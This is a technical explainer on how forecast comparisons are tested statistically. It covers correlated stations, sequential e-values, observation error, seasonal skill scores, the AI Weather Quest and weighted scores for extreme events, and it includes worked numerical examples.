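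### Many places on the same day

Twenty stations over 365 days supply 7,300 score differences, but these are far from independent. If the differences at any two stations on the same day have a correlation of 0.5, averaging over the 20 stations reduces the variance only about as much as averaging over two independent stations would. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) therefore averages the differences across cities and then tests the series with one number per date. New York and Philadelphia often share the same weather system, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence for the market's advantage. That advantage was about 10 to 11% and remained significant at the 1% level.

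Mapping skill shows where one system is better, which a single average can't do. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) maps the skill of Australian heatwave warnings against a baseline that never issues a warning. At the shortest lead time, the warnings had positive skill over most of Australia, but the improvement was statistically significant only across most of the northern half.

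Maps like this involve a separate test at every place. Gneiting and colleagues had 29,040 grid points. If two models were equally good everywhere, about 1,450 of those points would still show a difference at the 5% level. Meteorologists often limit these false positives with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is below 0.05 × i/m, and declares the i smallest p-values significant.

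Suppose five stations have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.035, 0.041 and 0.20. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first two stations pass, although four p-values are below 0.05. The procedure keeps the expected share of declared findings that are false at or below 5%, if the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way. *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts* (2018) applies the procedure to Diebold–Mariano tests at each station.

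### Looking at the results as they arrive

When new forecasts arrive every day, stopping a comparison as soon as the result becomes significant raises the chance of finding a false difference. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 forecasts from two equally good forecasters. An evaluator who ran a 5% t-test after 150, 300, 450 and 600 forecasts, and stopped at the first significant result, found a false difference 12% of the time.

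Some tests replace the p-value with an e-value, which can be read as the capital of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. Suppose an established forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and a new one gives 50%. The hypothesis is that the established forecaster is at least as good under the Brier score, which is true if the actual chance of rain is at most 40%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. The gambler suspects that the actual chance is 45%. Her capital is multiplied by 0.45/0.40 = 1.125 if it rains and by 0.55/0.60 = 0.917 if it doesn't. If the actual chance is 40%, the average factor is 0.4 × 1.125 + 0.6 × 0.917 = 1, and at lower chances it is below 1.

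If the hypothesis holds every day, a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. So the evaluator can check the capital every day and reject the hypothesis when it reaches 20. For forecasts several days ahead, the method needs a correction because some bets are still open when the evaluator wants to stop.

This freedom reduces the test's power. Henzi and Ziegel compared two statistical corrections of ECMWF's rain forecasts at four European airports. For five-day forecasts at Brussels, the mean Brier scores were 0.161 and 0.171. The Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.0002, while the e-value was 17, which is strong evidence but short of the 20 needed to reject at the 5% level.

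The hypothesis also requires the first forecaster to be at least as good on every occasion, so rejecting it shows only that the other one was sometimes better. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead test which forecaster is better on average. They compute a confidence sequence, a series of intervals for the average score difference so far, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. In a comparison of 25,165 baseball forecasts, the sequence showed the Las Vegas betting odds ahead of the website FiveThirtyEight from about the 10,000th game onward.

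Their main method assumes almost nothing except that the scores are bounded, as the Brier score is. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to several forecasters at once and to the CRPS, because one can calculate a bound on the difference between two forecasts' CRPS before the outcome is known. A weather service that monitors a new model every week has good reason to accept the loss of power. For a fixed archive of past forecasts, the Diebold–Mariano test is usually the better choice, provided nobody chose the period after seeing the results.

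### Errors in the observations

All these methods treat the observation as the truth. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that proper scores then favour good forecasts of the observations instead of good forecasts of the weather, and that the scores depend on the quality of the observations. If the true temperature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a forecaster who issues that distribution has an expected CRPS of 1.13 °C when the thermometer is exact, and 1.27 °C when it has independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A better thermometer would therefore improve her score even if her forecasts stayed the same.

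Observation errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a tornado strikes a district on 10% of the days under study, but observers miss half of the tornadoes. A forecaster who correctly says 10% gets an expected Brier score of 0.0500 against the reports. One who says 5% gets a better score, 0.0475, and more data would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

Ferro gives a general way to correct proper scores for events and categories. In the tornado example, the evaluator can score a forecast p as p² when nobody reports a tornado and as 2(1 − p)² − p² when somebody does. Each report stands for two tornadoes, one of which was recorded as a day without a tornado, and subtracting p² removes the penalty wrongly given for that day. The expected scores become 0.0900 for the forecaster who says 10% and 0.0925 for the one who says 5%, the same as with perfect observations. The correction is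 right only on average, and a single corrected score can be negative.

For numerical quantities, Ferro corrects the Dawid–Sebastiani score, log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ², which uses only the forecast's mean μ and variance σ². Observation error with variance ω² adds ω² to the expected squared error, so a natural correction is to subtract ω² from (y − μ)². In the thermometer example, a forecaster who overstates the variance as 5 gets a better expected score without the correction than one who states the true variance of 4 (2.61 against 2.64, where lower is better). With the correction, the forecaster who states 4 scores better (2.39 against 2.41).

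The evaluator can also add the observation error to the forecasts, for instance by adding random errors to every ensemble member. According to slides from a 2007 ECMWF workshop, this treats the error as part of the forecasting problem, which makes sense if the forecast describes a wide area and the station measures a single point. Removing the error from the observations treats the instrument as the source. The choice hardly matters for a rank histogram but matters for forecasts of events, because added noise makes the forecasts less able to separate one case from another.

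Every correction for observation error requires knowing how large the errors are. In *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018), Bessac and Naveau study errors that add to the true value and errors that multiply it, as may happen with rain gauges. They argue that evaluators should look at the whole distribution of scores, since the mean alone may not show how well a score separates good forecasts from poor ones. Their calculations assume that the error distributions are known, but they rarely are.

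Evaluators can at least repeat a comparison with a second set of observations. Ramon and colleagues did this for seasonal wind forecasts and warned against choosing arbitrarily between a reanalysis and station data. Gneiting and colleagues found that the ranking of models for near-surface temperature changed with the reference data. A significance test that uses only one reference cannot detect this.

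## Seasonal outlooks and climate models

The present state of the atmosphere is of little use for forecasting more than two or three weeks ahead. Forecasters can still predict something about a later week or season as a whole, because the ocean, the land surface and a few slow patterns in the atmosphere make some conditions more likely than others. Sub-seasonal forecasts cover two to six weeks ahead, and seasonal outlooks cover the months after that. Both usually give probabilities for an average or a total, such as a week's mean temperature or a winter's rainfall.

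### Thirds, fifths and the ranked probability skill score

Forecasters divide past values for the place and time of year into equally common categories, usually thirds for a seasonal outlook and often fifths for a weekly one. A forecast based only on the climate gives each third a probability of 33%, or each fifth 20%. Because the category limits are set separately for each place, the top fifth is equally common in Norway and Niger, and pooling the two doesn't create the false skill that Hamill and Juras found in their example of islands.

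The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) compares a forecaster's RPS, the sum of squared differences between cumulative probabilities, with the RPS of these equal chances:

RPSS = 1 − (sum of the forecaster's RPS ÷ sum of the RPS of equal chances)

Suppose a forecaster gives the five temperature categories, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. If the week falls in the warmest category, her ranked probability score is 0.765, where lower is better. If it falls in the coldest, her score is 1.765. A forecast of equal chances scores 1.2 in both cases. If her probabilities are right, her expected score is 0.735, against 0.80 for equal chances, which is a skill of 0.08. To achieve even this low skill, she would need to know every week which end of the range is three times as likely as the other.

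A warming climate can produce some of this skill. If temperatures at a place have risen by 0.3 standard deviations since the years that define the categories, 29% of weeks now fall in what was the top fifth. A forecaster who issues the shifted distribution every week has a skill of 0.05, although she knows nothing about any particular week. All competing systems can use the trend, so it affects their ranking less than it affects claims that a system has any skill.

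### Short records and small ensembles

A winter outlook can be checked against only one outcome a year. If an outlook always gives 50% to one of the outer thirds, 33% to the middle and 17% to the other outer third, and these probabilities are correct, its skill is 0.125, which is high. But its average advantage over a forecast of equal chances is 0.056 per winter, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so it takes about 80 winters for this advantage to reach two standard errors.

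Forecasting centres therefore run their current model on past dates. These reforecasts typically cover 20 to 30 years, which is still fewer than 80. Pooling forecasts for many places adds less information than the same number of independent forecasts would, because an El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, affects the weather across much of the world in the same winter.

Reforecasts also tend to use few runs because centres have to produce them for decades of past dates. If the runs come from the same distribution as the outcome, using the fraction of M runs in each category as the forecast probability multiplies the expected RPS by 1 + 1/M. A model with a true skill of 0.05 then appears to have a skill of −0.045 with 10 runs, 0.012 with 25 and 0.04 with 100.

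Müller, Appenzeller and colleagues (2005), in *A Debiased Ranked Probability Skill Score to Evaluate Probabilistic Ensemble Forecasts with Small Ensemble Sizes*, tried two remedies for the bias that small ensembles cause in the skill score. Replacing the squared differences with absolute ones removes the bias, but the resulting score is not strictly proper. They preferred to keep the squares and give the climatological reference the same sampling error as an ensemble of M members, the size of the forecast ensemble. If the forecast ensemble is reliable, the factor 1 + 1/M then appears in both the forecast's score and the reference's score, and cancels. A fair score instead removes the sampling error from the forecast's own score.

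The correction removes the bias, but a short reforecast record still makes skill hard to detect. For a hypothetical system with 40 runs and 15 years of reforecasts, Müller and colleagues found statistically significant skill only when the predictable signal was larger than about 0.3 times the unpredictable noise.

### Climatology as a harsh reference

Simon Mason (2004), in *On Using "Climatology" as a Reference Strategy*, objected to climatology as the reference forecast for the Brier skill score and the RPSS. A forecaster who departs from climatology without any information has negative expected skill, so zero skill is a demanding standard, and a forecast with a negative score can still contain useful information.

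For example, an outlook gives a warm season a 50% chance in half of the years and a 17% chance in the other half. Warm seasons follow 40% of the higher forecasts and 27% of the lower ones. They are more common after the higher forecasts, but by less than the forecasts imply. The table gives the forecasts' Brier skill against climatology and against random guessing, in which the same probabilities are issued in an order unrelated to the outcomes.

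| Probabilities issued | Skill against climatology | Skill against random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 17% | −0.025 | 0.089 |
| 40% and 27% (calibrated) | 0.020 | 0.039 |

Skill against random guessing is positive whenever the event becomes more frequent as the forecast probability rises. When the forecasts are right on average, skill against climatology requires the observed frequency to rise at least half as fast as the forecast probability. Here it rises by 13 percentage points while the forecast rises by 33, so the forecasts have no skill against climatology.

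The last column also shows that the alternative skill score is not strictly proper, a weakness Mason acknowledged. The exaggerated forecasts get more than twice the skill of the calibrated ones, because exaggerating makes the random reference worse. Random guessing is a reasonable reference for testing whether a model contains any signal, but climatology is better for evaluating probabilities that people will use without adjustment.

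### The AI Weather Quest

ECMWF has run the AI Weather Quest, a public competition in sub-seasonal forecasting, since August 2025. Each week, teams submit forecasts for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. They give the probability of each quintile for temperature and rainfall over land and for air pressure globally, on a 1.5-degree grid.

According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, the limits of the fifths come from 100 weekly values, taken from five dates around the target date in each of 20 years. The outcomes come from the first release of the ERA5 reanalysis. The organisers add up the area-weighted RPS over all weeks and places, then divide by the same sum for climatology. This avoids most of the incentive to hedge that comes from averaging weekly skill scores. To be ranked for a 13-week season, a team must submit forecasts from the same model every week, so teams can't skip the difficult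 weeks.

More than 45 teams and 200 people from over 20 countries took part in the first year of the AI Weather Quest (ECMWF, 2026). Loegel, Talib and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* that 5 of the 13 models that qualified for the full ranking in September to November 2025 had positive skill, as did 7 of the 18 that qualified in December to February. The rest did no better than climatology, which gives every category a probability of 20%.

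MicroDuet, from a team led by researchers at Microsoft, won both of those seasons. FengshunHybrid, which combines machine-learned and physics-based forecasts, won the third season, March to May (WMO, 2026). It came from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University. The same team's FengshunAdjust, which uses no physics-based forecasts, was leading the fourth season before it ended.

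The winning margins look small in absolute terms. The table uses figures from ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026) to compare ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with LPM, which finished second for the earlier week and third for the later one in December to February.

| Variable | LPM, days 19–25 | ECMWF ensemble, days 19–25 | LPM, days 26–32 | ECMWF ensemble, days 26–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
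| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rainfall | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

Lu Peng, a forecaster at the Jiangsu Climate Center, developed LPM alone, and it involves no training. It computes probabilities from ECMWF's ensemble twice, once with limits from the model's past forecasts and once with limits from ERA5, after subtracting the average error of recent weeks for temperature and pressure. It then blends the two sets of probabilities. Another team, CLINT, reached the top five in much the same way, by adjusting the bias of ECMWF's ensemble and combining forecasts from successive start dates. CLINT had set out to build an AI system but reached the top five without it, according to the team's presentation to the WMO.

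Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, tested the best entry of each type against ECMWF's ensemble over the first two seasons. MicroDuet, which corrects that ensemble, was significantly better for every variable and lead time. The best purely data-driven entry and the best hybrid showed few significant gains except for rainfall. Choosing the best entries after seeing the scores somewhat favours them over ECMWF's ensemble, so the weak result for data-driven models is more convincing.

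Talib and colleagues interpreted the rise from five skilful models to seven, and the better scores among lower-ranked teams, as a sign that teams were refining their systems. The Quest's advisory board later asked whether this was true. According to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026), much of the growth came from new models joining, and the number of skilful models among those that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks stayed fairly stable. Skill was also higher during the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event and recent heatwaves, so scores can improve in a later season because the atmosphere was easier to predict.

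For its second year, the Quest adds forecasts of the number of tropical storm days and the phase of the Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO), a band of tropical cloud and rain that travels eastward around the globe over one or two months. The organisers score the MJO forecasts with the Brier skill score instead of the RPSS, because the RPSS is designed for ordered categories and the MJO's eight phases form a cycle with no lowest or highest. An extra category covers an inactive MJO.

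### Probabilistic bias correction

MicroDuet relies on probabilistic bias correction (PBC), which Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, developed at Microsoft Research and several universities. PBC leaves the weather model alone and corrects its probabilities:

1. Count the fraction of ensemble runs below each of the four limits between the fifths.
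2. Correct these fractions with a method called Debias++, which learns a separate adjustment for each place, date and limit by minimising the error of past probability forecasts.
3. Separately, blend the original fractions with recent observations and climatology, using a method called Persistence++.
4. Turn both results into valid cumulative probabilities, which can't fall from one limit to the next, and average them.

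Guan and colleagues retrained PBC for every day of the test period using only data available at the time. They compared it with ECMWF's standard correction, which replaces the observed limits with the model's own, computed from its reforecasts. If the model is always 1 °C too warm, so are its limits, and the error cancels. The table covers forecasts for 2016 to 2024.

| Variable | Skill with ECMWF's correction | Improvement with PBC | Grid cells where PBC was better |
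|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.07–0.10 | 26–37% | 91–92% |
| Pressure | 0.06–0.11 | 16–32% | 89–91% |
| Rainfall | near 0 | from near 0 to clearly positive | 98% |

The percentages describe gains on small numbers. A 30% gain on 0.08, for example, is 0.024. Neighbouring grid cells have similar weather, so a result that holds in 98% of cells is much weaker evidence than one that holds in 98% of the same number of independent tests. Part of the gain may also come from smoothing. ECMWF's ensemble had 51 runs until June 2023, and raw fractions from 51 runs lose about 0.02 of skill to sampling error, which is a large share of the improvement. Users still benefit from the smoothing.

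The Quest is a test that the developers couldn't tune to. MicroDuet averages the PBC forecasts made from ECMWF's ensemble and from PoET, a neural network that adjusts the same ensemble. In the first season, MicroDuet beat 34 teams and the corrected models of six forecasting centres for every variable and lead time. Its skill for rainfall was 0.06 to 0.07, whereas all six centres' models did worse than climatology. In 2025, PBC doubled the average skill of AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's machine-learned model, from 0.03.

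Guan and colleagues also trained PBC on twentieths of the distribution to forecast extremes. For the hottest 5% of weeks, three weeks ahead, it improved skill by 51% over ECMWF's correction, which had a skill of 0.07. They report larger gains for catalogued floods, 76–92% over the raw ensemble, but those scores cover only areas around floods that happened. A method that raised the chance of heavy rain everywhere would also score well in those areas, so the result for all weeks is stronger evidence.

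### AIFS-SUBS

ECMWF designed AIFS-SUBS to run for six weeks without drifting. It advances the weather 24 hours per step instead of 6, so a six-week forecast takes 42 steps instead of 168 and accumulates less error. ECMWF estimates that each forecast uses about 1/200 of the energy of one from the physics-based model, which has a finer grid and many more vertical levels.

A short record is a bigger problem for a machine-learned model than for a physics-based one, because the years kept for testing can't be used for training. ECMWF set aside five years for testing, 2007 to 2011, whereas sub-seasonal forecasters usually test on about 20. It ran ten-member forecasts from five dates a month and scored weekly averages with the fair CRPS. The averages were departures from each model's own climatology, which removes constant errors from the comparison.

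Outside the tropics in the Northern Hemisphere, AIFS-SUBS matched the physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times. In the tropics it was better in the first two weeks and about equal afterwards, though some temperature forecasts were notably worse in weeks five and six. Its forecasts of MJO cloud and rain had a correlation above 0.5 with observations for 33 days, compared with 25 for the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF cautions that five years contain few independent episodes and that the result may depend on the period.

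Sudden stratospheric warmings, in which the winds high above the pole weaken and reverse within days, are rarer still. They often bring cold spells to northern Europe in the following weeks. The test years contain only four, too few for a score, so ECMWF counted the warmings that arose inside the forecast runs themselves. There were 112 in AIFS-SUBS and 98 in the physics-based ensemble, and about half in each had a strong effect at the surface. This checks that AIFS-SUBS produces warmings about as often as the physics-based ensemble, but it doesn't test whether it predicts them at the right time. ECMWF also reports that, 17 days ahead, 45 members of a real forecast predicted a warming on 10 November 2026. This is weak evidence, because it is a single success that the developers chose to publish.

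The model was also trained on years before and after the test years, so it may have learned trends that a real forecaster wouldn't know. The Quest avoids this problem. ECMWF entered AIFSgaia, a version trained only on ERA5. Over 29 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026, it had about the same average RPSS as the physics-based ensemble. It was worse for temperature, equal for pressure and significantly better for rainfall in the third week.

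### Comparing climates instead of days

Climate models simulate decades or centuries, usually from a starting point far in the past, and their weather soon stops following the actual sequence of days. A model's 12 July 1995 is a possible July day in the climate of the 1990s, so comparing it with the real 12 July 1995 makes no sense. Evaluators instead compare distributions, such as those of each year's highest temperature in the model and in the observations.

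They need a measure of distance between two distributions, and a proper score supplies one through its divergence, the extra penalty for reporting the wrong distribution. For the CRPS this is the integrated quadratic distance,

d(F, G) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

where F is the model's CDF and G is the CDF of the real climate. But nobody knows G. Evaluators have only a record of n years, whose CDF Ĝ rises in steps of 1/n. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using Proper Divergence Functions to Evaluate Climate Models*, require that a model with the true distribution should still have the smallest expected distance from such a record. If the years are independent, the integrated quadratic distance meets this requirement, because

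average of d(F, Ĝ) = d(F, G) + (1/n) ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx

and the second term is the same for every model. Several distances in common use fail the test. One is the area between the two CDFs, ∫|F(x) − G(x)| dx, also known as the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance.

The absolute difference between a model's probability and the observed frequency can favor a model that never produces an extreme. Suppose the hottest day of the year exceeds a certain temperature in 2% of years, and the record covers 30 years. The chance that the record contains no such year is 55%. The expected absolute difference is 0.0200 for a model that never reaches the temperature and 0.0218 for a model with the correct 2%. The expected squared difference favors the correct model, at 0.00065 against 0.00105.

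*Evaluating the performance of climate models based on Wasserstein distance* (Vissio, Lembo and colleagues, 2020) proposes ranking climate models by that distance. The distance is biased when computed from a finite record, but the bias shrinks as the record grows. It therefore matters little with thousands of roughly independent values and most for annual extremes, which supply one value a year. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the divergence of the logarithmic score, is proper, but evaluators must first sort the data into bins, and it becomes infinite if a model never produces a value in a bin where one was observed.

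Suppose the true distribution of the year's highest temperature is normal, with mean 32 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. The table gives the integrated quadratic distance between this distribution and those of four models, which are also normal.

| Model | Distance from the real climate (°C) | Expected distance from a 30-year record (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.038 |
| Standard deviation of 3 °C | 0.056 | 0.093 |
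| Standard deviation of 1 °C | 0.092 | 0.129 |
| 1 °C too warm | 0.140 | 0.177 |

Even a perfect model has an expected distance above zero, because the observed CDF comes from a limited number of years, so evaluators need to know how small a distance could reasonably be. The model's CDF also comes from a limited number of simulated years, which adds a similar term that, unlike the first, depends on the model. A centre that supplied one simulation is therefore at a disadvantage against a centre that supplied ten, unless the evaluator subtracts that term, as the fair CRPS does.

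In a 2013 paper, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues ranked fifteen climate models by comparing their temperature extremes with a reanalysis. In 2020, Thorarinsdottir, Sillmann and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Evaluation of CMIP5 and CMIP6 simulations of historical surface air temperature extremes using proper evaluation methods*. It covers two generations of models from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. The researchers computed the integrated quadratic distance for the highest and lowest temperature of each month over Europe and North America.

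They also compared observational data sets with one another to see how small a distance could be. Several models came about as close to the reference data as another data set did, so ranking those models more finely would mean little. More of the newer models than the older ones ranked near the top when the reference was the ERA5 reanalysis. Against HadEX2, which is built from weather station data, the two generations performed about equally. The ranking also changed with the region, the season and the choice of highest or lowest temperature.

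These distances compare one quantity at a time. A model may have the right distribution of monthly maxima and still produce heatwaves that are too short or that occur in the wrong years of an El Niño cycle. Evaluators can score the length of hot spells or the joint distribution of heat and drought in the same way, but each additional quantity leaves fewer independent values to compare.

### Climates that nobody has observed

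People use climate models mainly to learn about the future climate, and a good match with the past is only indirect evidence that a model's projections are accurate. In a simple calculation, warming is the model's sensitivity multiplied by the forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre (W/m²). A model with a sensitivity of 0.5 °C per W/m² and a past forcing of 2 W/m² gives 1 °C of past warming, as does a model with a sensitivity of 1 °C per W/m² and a past forcing of 1 W/m². Both could match the historical distribution perfectly, but if the forcing reaches 4 W/m² in both, the first gives 2 °C of warming and the second 4 °C.

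Jeffrey Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that models with a high sensitivity tended to have a weak total forcing, largely because they included more cooling from airborne particles. This helped models with different sensitivities reproduce the same observed warming. Modellers also take the historical climate into account when they adjust uncertain parameters, so evaluators score the models partly against data that influenced their tuning.

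Old projections offer a more direct test, because some of the period they cover has now passed. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature published since 1970 with observations in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, and 14 were after allowing for differences between the assumed and actual forcing. This is good evidence for the global mean over a few decades, but it covers only one quantity and about 1 °C of warming. Projections of the hottest days in a particular region after 3 °C of warming can't be scored yet, because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

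## Forecasts of extreme events

People care most about forecasts of extremes, and they tend to judge them after a disaster. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists later won their appeal. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2008 became famous for it. In both cases the public looked at forecasts only because something extreme had happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that choosing cases this way can discredit even the best possible forecaster.

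### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a storm strikes on 5% of days. The table gives the mean Brier scores of three forecasters on storm days alone and then on all days. The third forecaster has skill and is calibrated. She forecasts a 41% chance of a storm on one day in ten and a 1% chance on the others.

| Forecast | Storm days only | All days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% every day | 0 | 0.95 |
| 5% every day | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
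| 41% or 1% | 0.462 | 0.033 |

A forecaster who predicts a storm every day gets a perfect score on storm days but a very poor one overall. A forecaster who expects people to check forecasts only after storms therefore has to choose between forecasting honestly and exaggerating the risk to look better.

Forecasts of full distributions have the same problem. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, the unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

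| Forecaster | Mean CRPS, all cases | Mean CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The perfect forecaster scores poorly on the largest outcomes because these are usually partly due to luck. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same effect in a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager reviews only the forecasts for such days, the forecasts will seem too low even if they are calibrated. The effect weakens as the predictable part grows, and when there is little noise the perfect forecaster also scores best on the extremes.

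Lerch and colleagues also found the dilemma in real data, using forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, about a tenth of the total, all four of their models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

### Why selecting by outcome makes a score improper

Selecting the extreme days amounts to multiplying each score by a weight w(y), which is 1 if the outcome is extreme and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster believes that the outcome has density g, she expects to pay

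∫ w(y) g(y) S(F, y) dy.

Apart from a constant factor, this is her expected score for an outcome with density proportional to w(y)g(y). Since S is proper, her best report is that density rather than g. For example, if she believes the temperature is normally distributed with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the evaluator keeps only days above 22 °C, her best report removes everything below 22 °C and scales the remaining 16% up to 100%. For a yes-or-no event, if the evaluator keeps only the cases where it occurred, her best report is 100%.

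The gains of probabilistic bias correction around catalogued floods, mentioned in the previous section, have this weakness.

A proper scoring rule remains proper when evaluators select days using only information that forecasters had beforehand. For example, an evaluator may keep only the days on which a reference model gave at least a 20% chance of a storm. The forecaster's beliefs also apply to those days, so she still expects the best score by reporting them honestly.

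### Weighting thresholds instead of days

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so an evaluator can emphasise extremes by giving more weight to high thresholds and keeping every day. Matheson and Winkler had the idea in 1976, and Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan developed it in 2011 as the threshold-weighted CRPS:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The weight now depends on the threshold x, not on the outcome. Each threshold still contributes a proper Brier score, so the total is proper for any nonnegative weight. The usual choice is w(x) = 1 above some threshold t and 0 below it.

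*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) shows that the threshold-weighted CRPS is the ordinary CRPS of transformed values. With the usual weight, the evaluator replaces every value below t with t, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computes the CRPS. For the earlier ensemble of 18, 20, 21 and 25 °C, with an outcome of 23 °C and a threshold of 22 °C, the members become 22, 22, 22 and 25 °C. They lie 1, 1, 1 and 2 °C from the outcome, an average of 1.25 °C. Three of the six pairs of members lie 3 °C apart and the others coincide, so the spread term is 18/32 = 0.5625 °C and the score is 0.6875 °C. The ordinary CRPS was 1.625 °C, and the difference of 0.9375 °C comes from thresholds below 22 °C.

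The score also counts days without an extreme. If the outcome had been 19 °C, it would have penalized the same ensemble by 0.1875 °C for the run that reached 25 °C. Scoring only the storm days omits this penalty for false alarms. In the simulation, with a threshold at the 95th percentile, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

If the weight is zero below the threshold, two forecasts that differ only there get the same score, so the weighted score is proper but not strictly proper. A weight that rises smoothly and is positive everywhere, or one that is 1 below the threshold and larger above it, makes the score strictly proper.

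Hajo Holzmann and Bernhard Klar proposed another remedy in 2017. Their outcome-weighted scores count only the extreme days, but they are proper because they first cut the forecast down to the part above the threshold. In the example, that part is the single run at 25 °C, and the score is 2 °C. Four runs at 25 °C would also score 2 °C, because the score does not depend on the probability the forecast gave to an extreme. Evaluators need a second score for that probability.

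The censored likelihood score, which Cees Diks and colleagues introduced in 2011, evaluates both the forecast probability of exceeding a threshold and the forecast distribution above it. If the outcome y exceeds the threshold, the score is −log f(y), where f is the forecast density. Otherwise, it is minus the log of the forecast probability of staying below the threshold. With a threshold of 22 °C, a normal forecast with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C scores 2.74 if 23 °C occurs and 0.17 if 19 °C occurs.

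Several moderate events can also cause damage together, as when a run of wet days ends in a flood. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel therefore apply the same kind of transformation to the energy score and the variogram score, so that evaluators can emphasise combinations of values across places or days.

### How much the weights help

Weighting a score toward rare events adds no information about them. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A Diebold–Mariano test on the ordinary logarithmic score does nearly the same thing. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at finding the right forecast.

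Threshold-weighted scores can favor the worse forecast at very high thresholds. Lerch and colleagues drew 100 values from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared two wrong forecasts, a light-tailed normal distribution and an equal mixture of that normal and the true distribution. The mixture has the better expected score under every proper rule. But as the threshold rose, tests with the threshold-weighted CRPS favored the mixture less often and the normal forecast more often. When no observation exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecast put above it, so the forecast with less probability there, in this case the normal, scores better.

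Weights are still useful for comparing imperfect forecasts, whose ranking depends on which errors the evaluator cares about. Waghmare and Ziegel point to the many proposals for tailoring scores to a region of interest for this reason. The threshold should be low enough that the data contain a fair number of exceedances.

### AI and physics-based models on extremes

Weather models trained on past data may have trouble forecasting events that are rare or absent in those data. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses threshold-weighted scores to compare three machine-learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. All four models forecast single values, so the paper first converts these to distributions by isotonic distributional regression, fitted on the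 test data. The resulting score measures how informative a forecast could be to a user who corrected it well.

The forecasts started twice a day from 1 January to 16 December 2020, 702 times in all, and ran 1 to 10 days ahead. They covered temperature, wind speed, air pressure and daily precipitation on a grid of 29,040 points. The thresholds at each point were quantiles of the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2019, up to the highest value on record, and separate records for each calendar month. The test period contained 28,490 monthly record highs for temperature and 3,500 record lows.

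The ranking hardly changed with the threshold. GraphCast and FuXi were generally best, and GraphCast beat the physics-based model on monthly records for every variable and lead time. There were exceptions and weak spots:

- For values above the 99th percentile, FuXi had the best score in 28.2% of the combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26.3% and the physics-based model in 19.3%.
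- In 96.9% of these combinations, no single model was significantly better than all the others. A year of forecasts contains only about seven cases above the 99th percentile at each place, so this is not surprising. In 3.4% of the combinations, though, every available machine-learned model significantly beat the physics-based one.
- Ten days ahead, FuXi did worse than a seasonal climatology at many places.

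ERA5 was both the training data for the machine-learned models and the truth in the test, which might favour them, so Biegert and colleagues repeated the comparison with ECMWF's operational analyses. GraphCast still generally beat the physics-based model on records, while Pangu-Weather did so mainly for low pressure and strong wind. However, the developers had tuned the version of GraphCast used in this check on data for 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, and this weakens the check.

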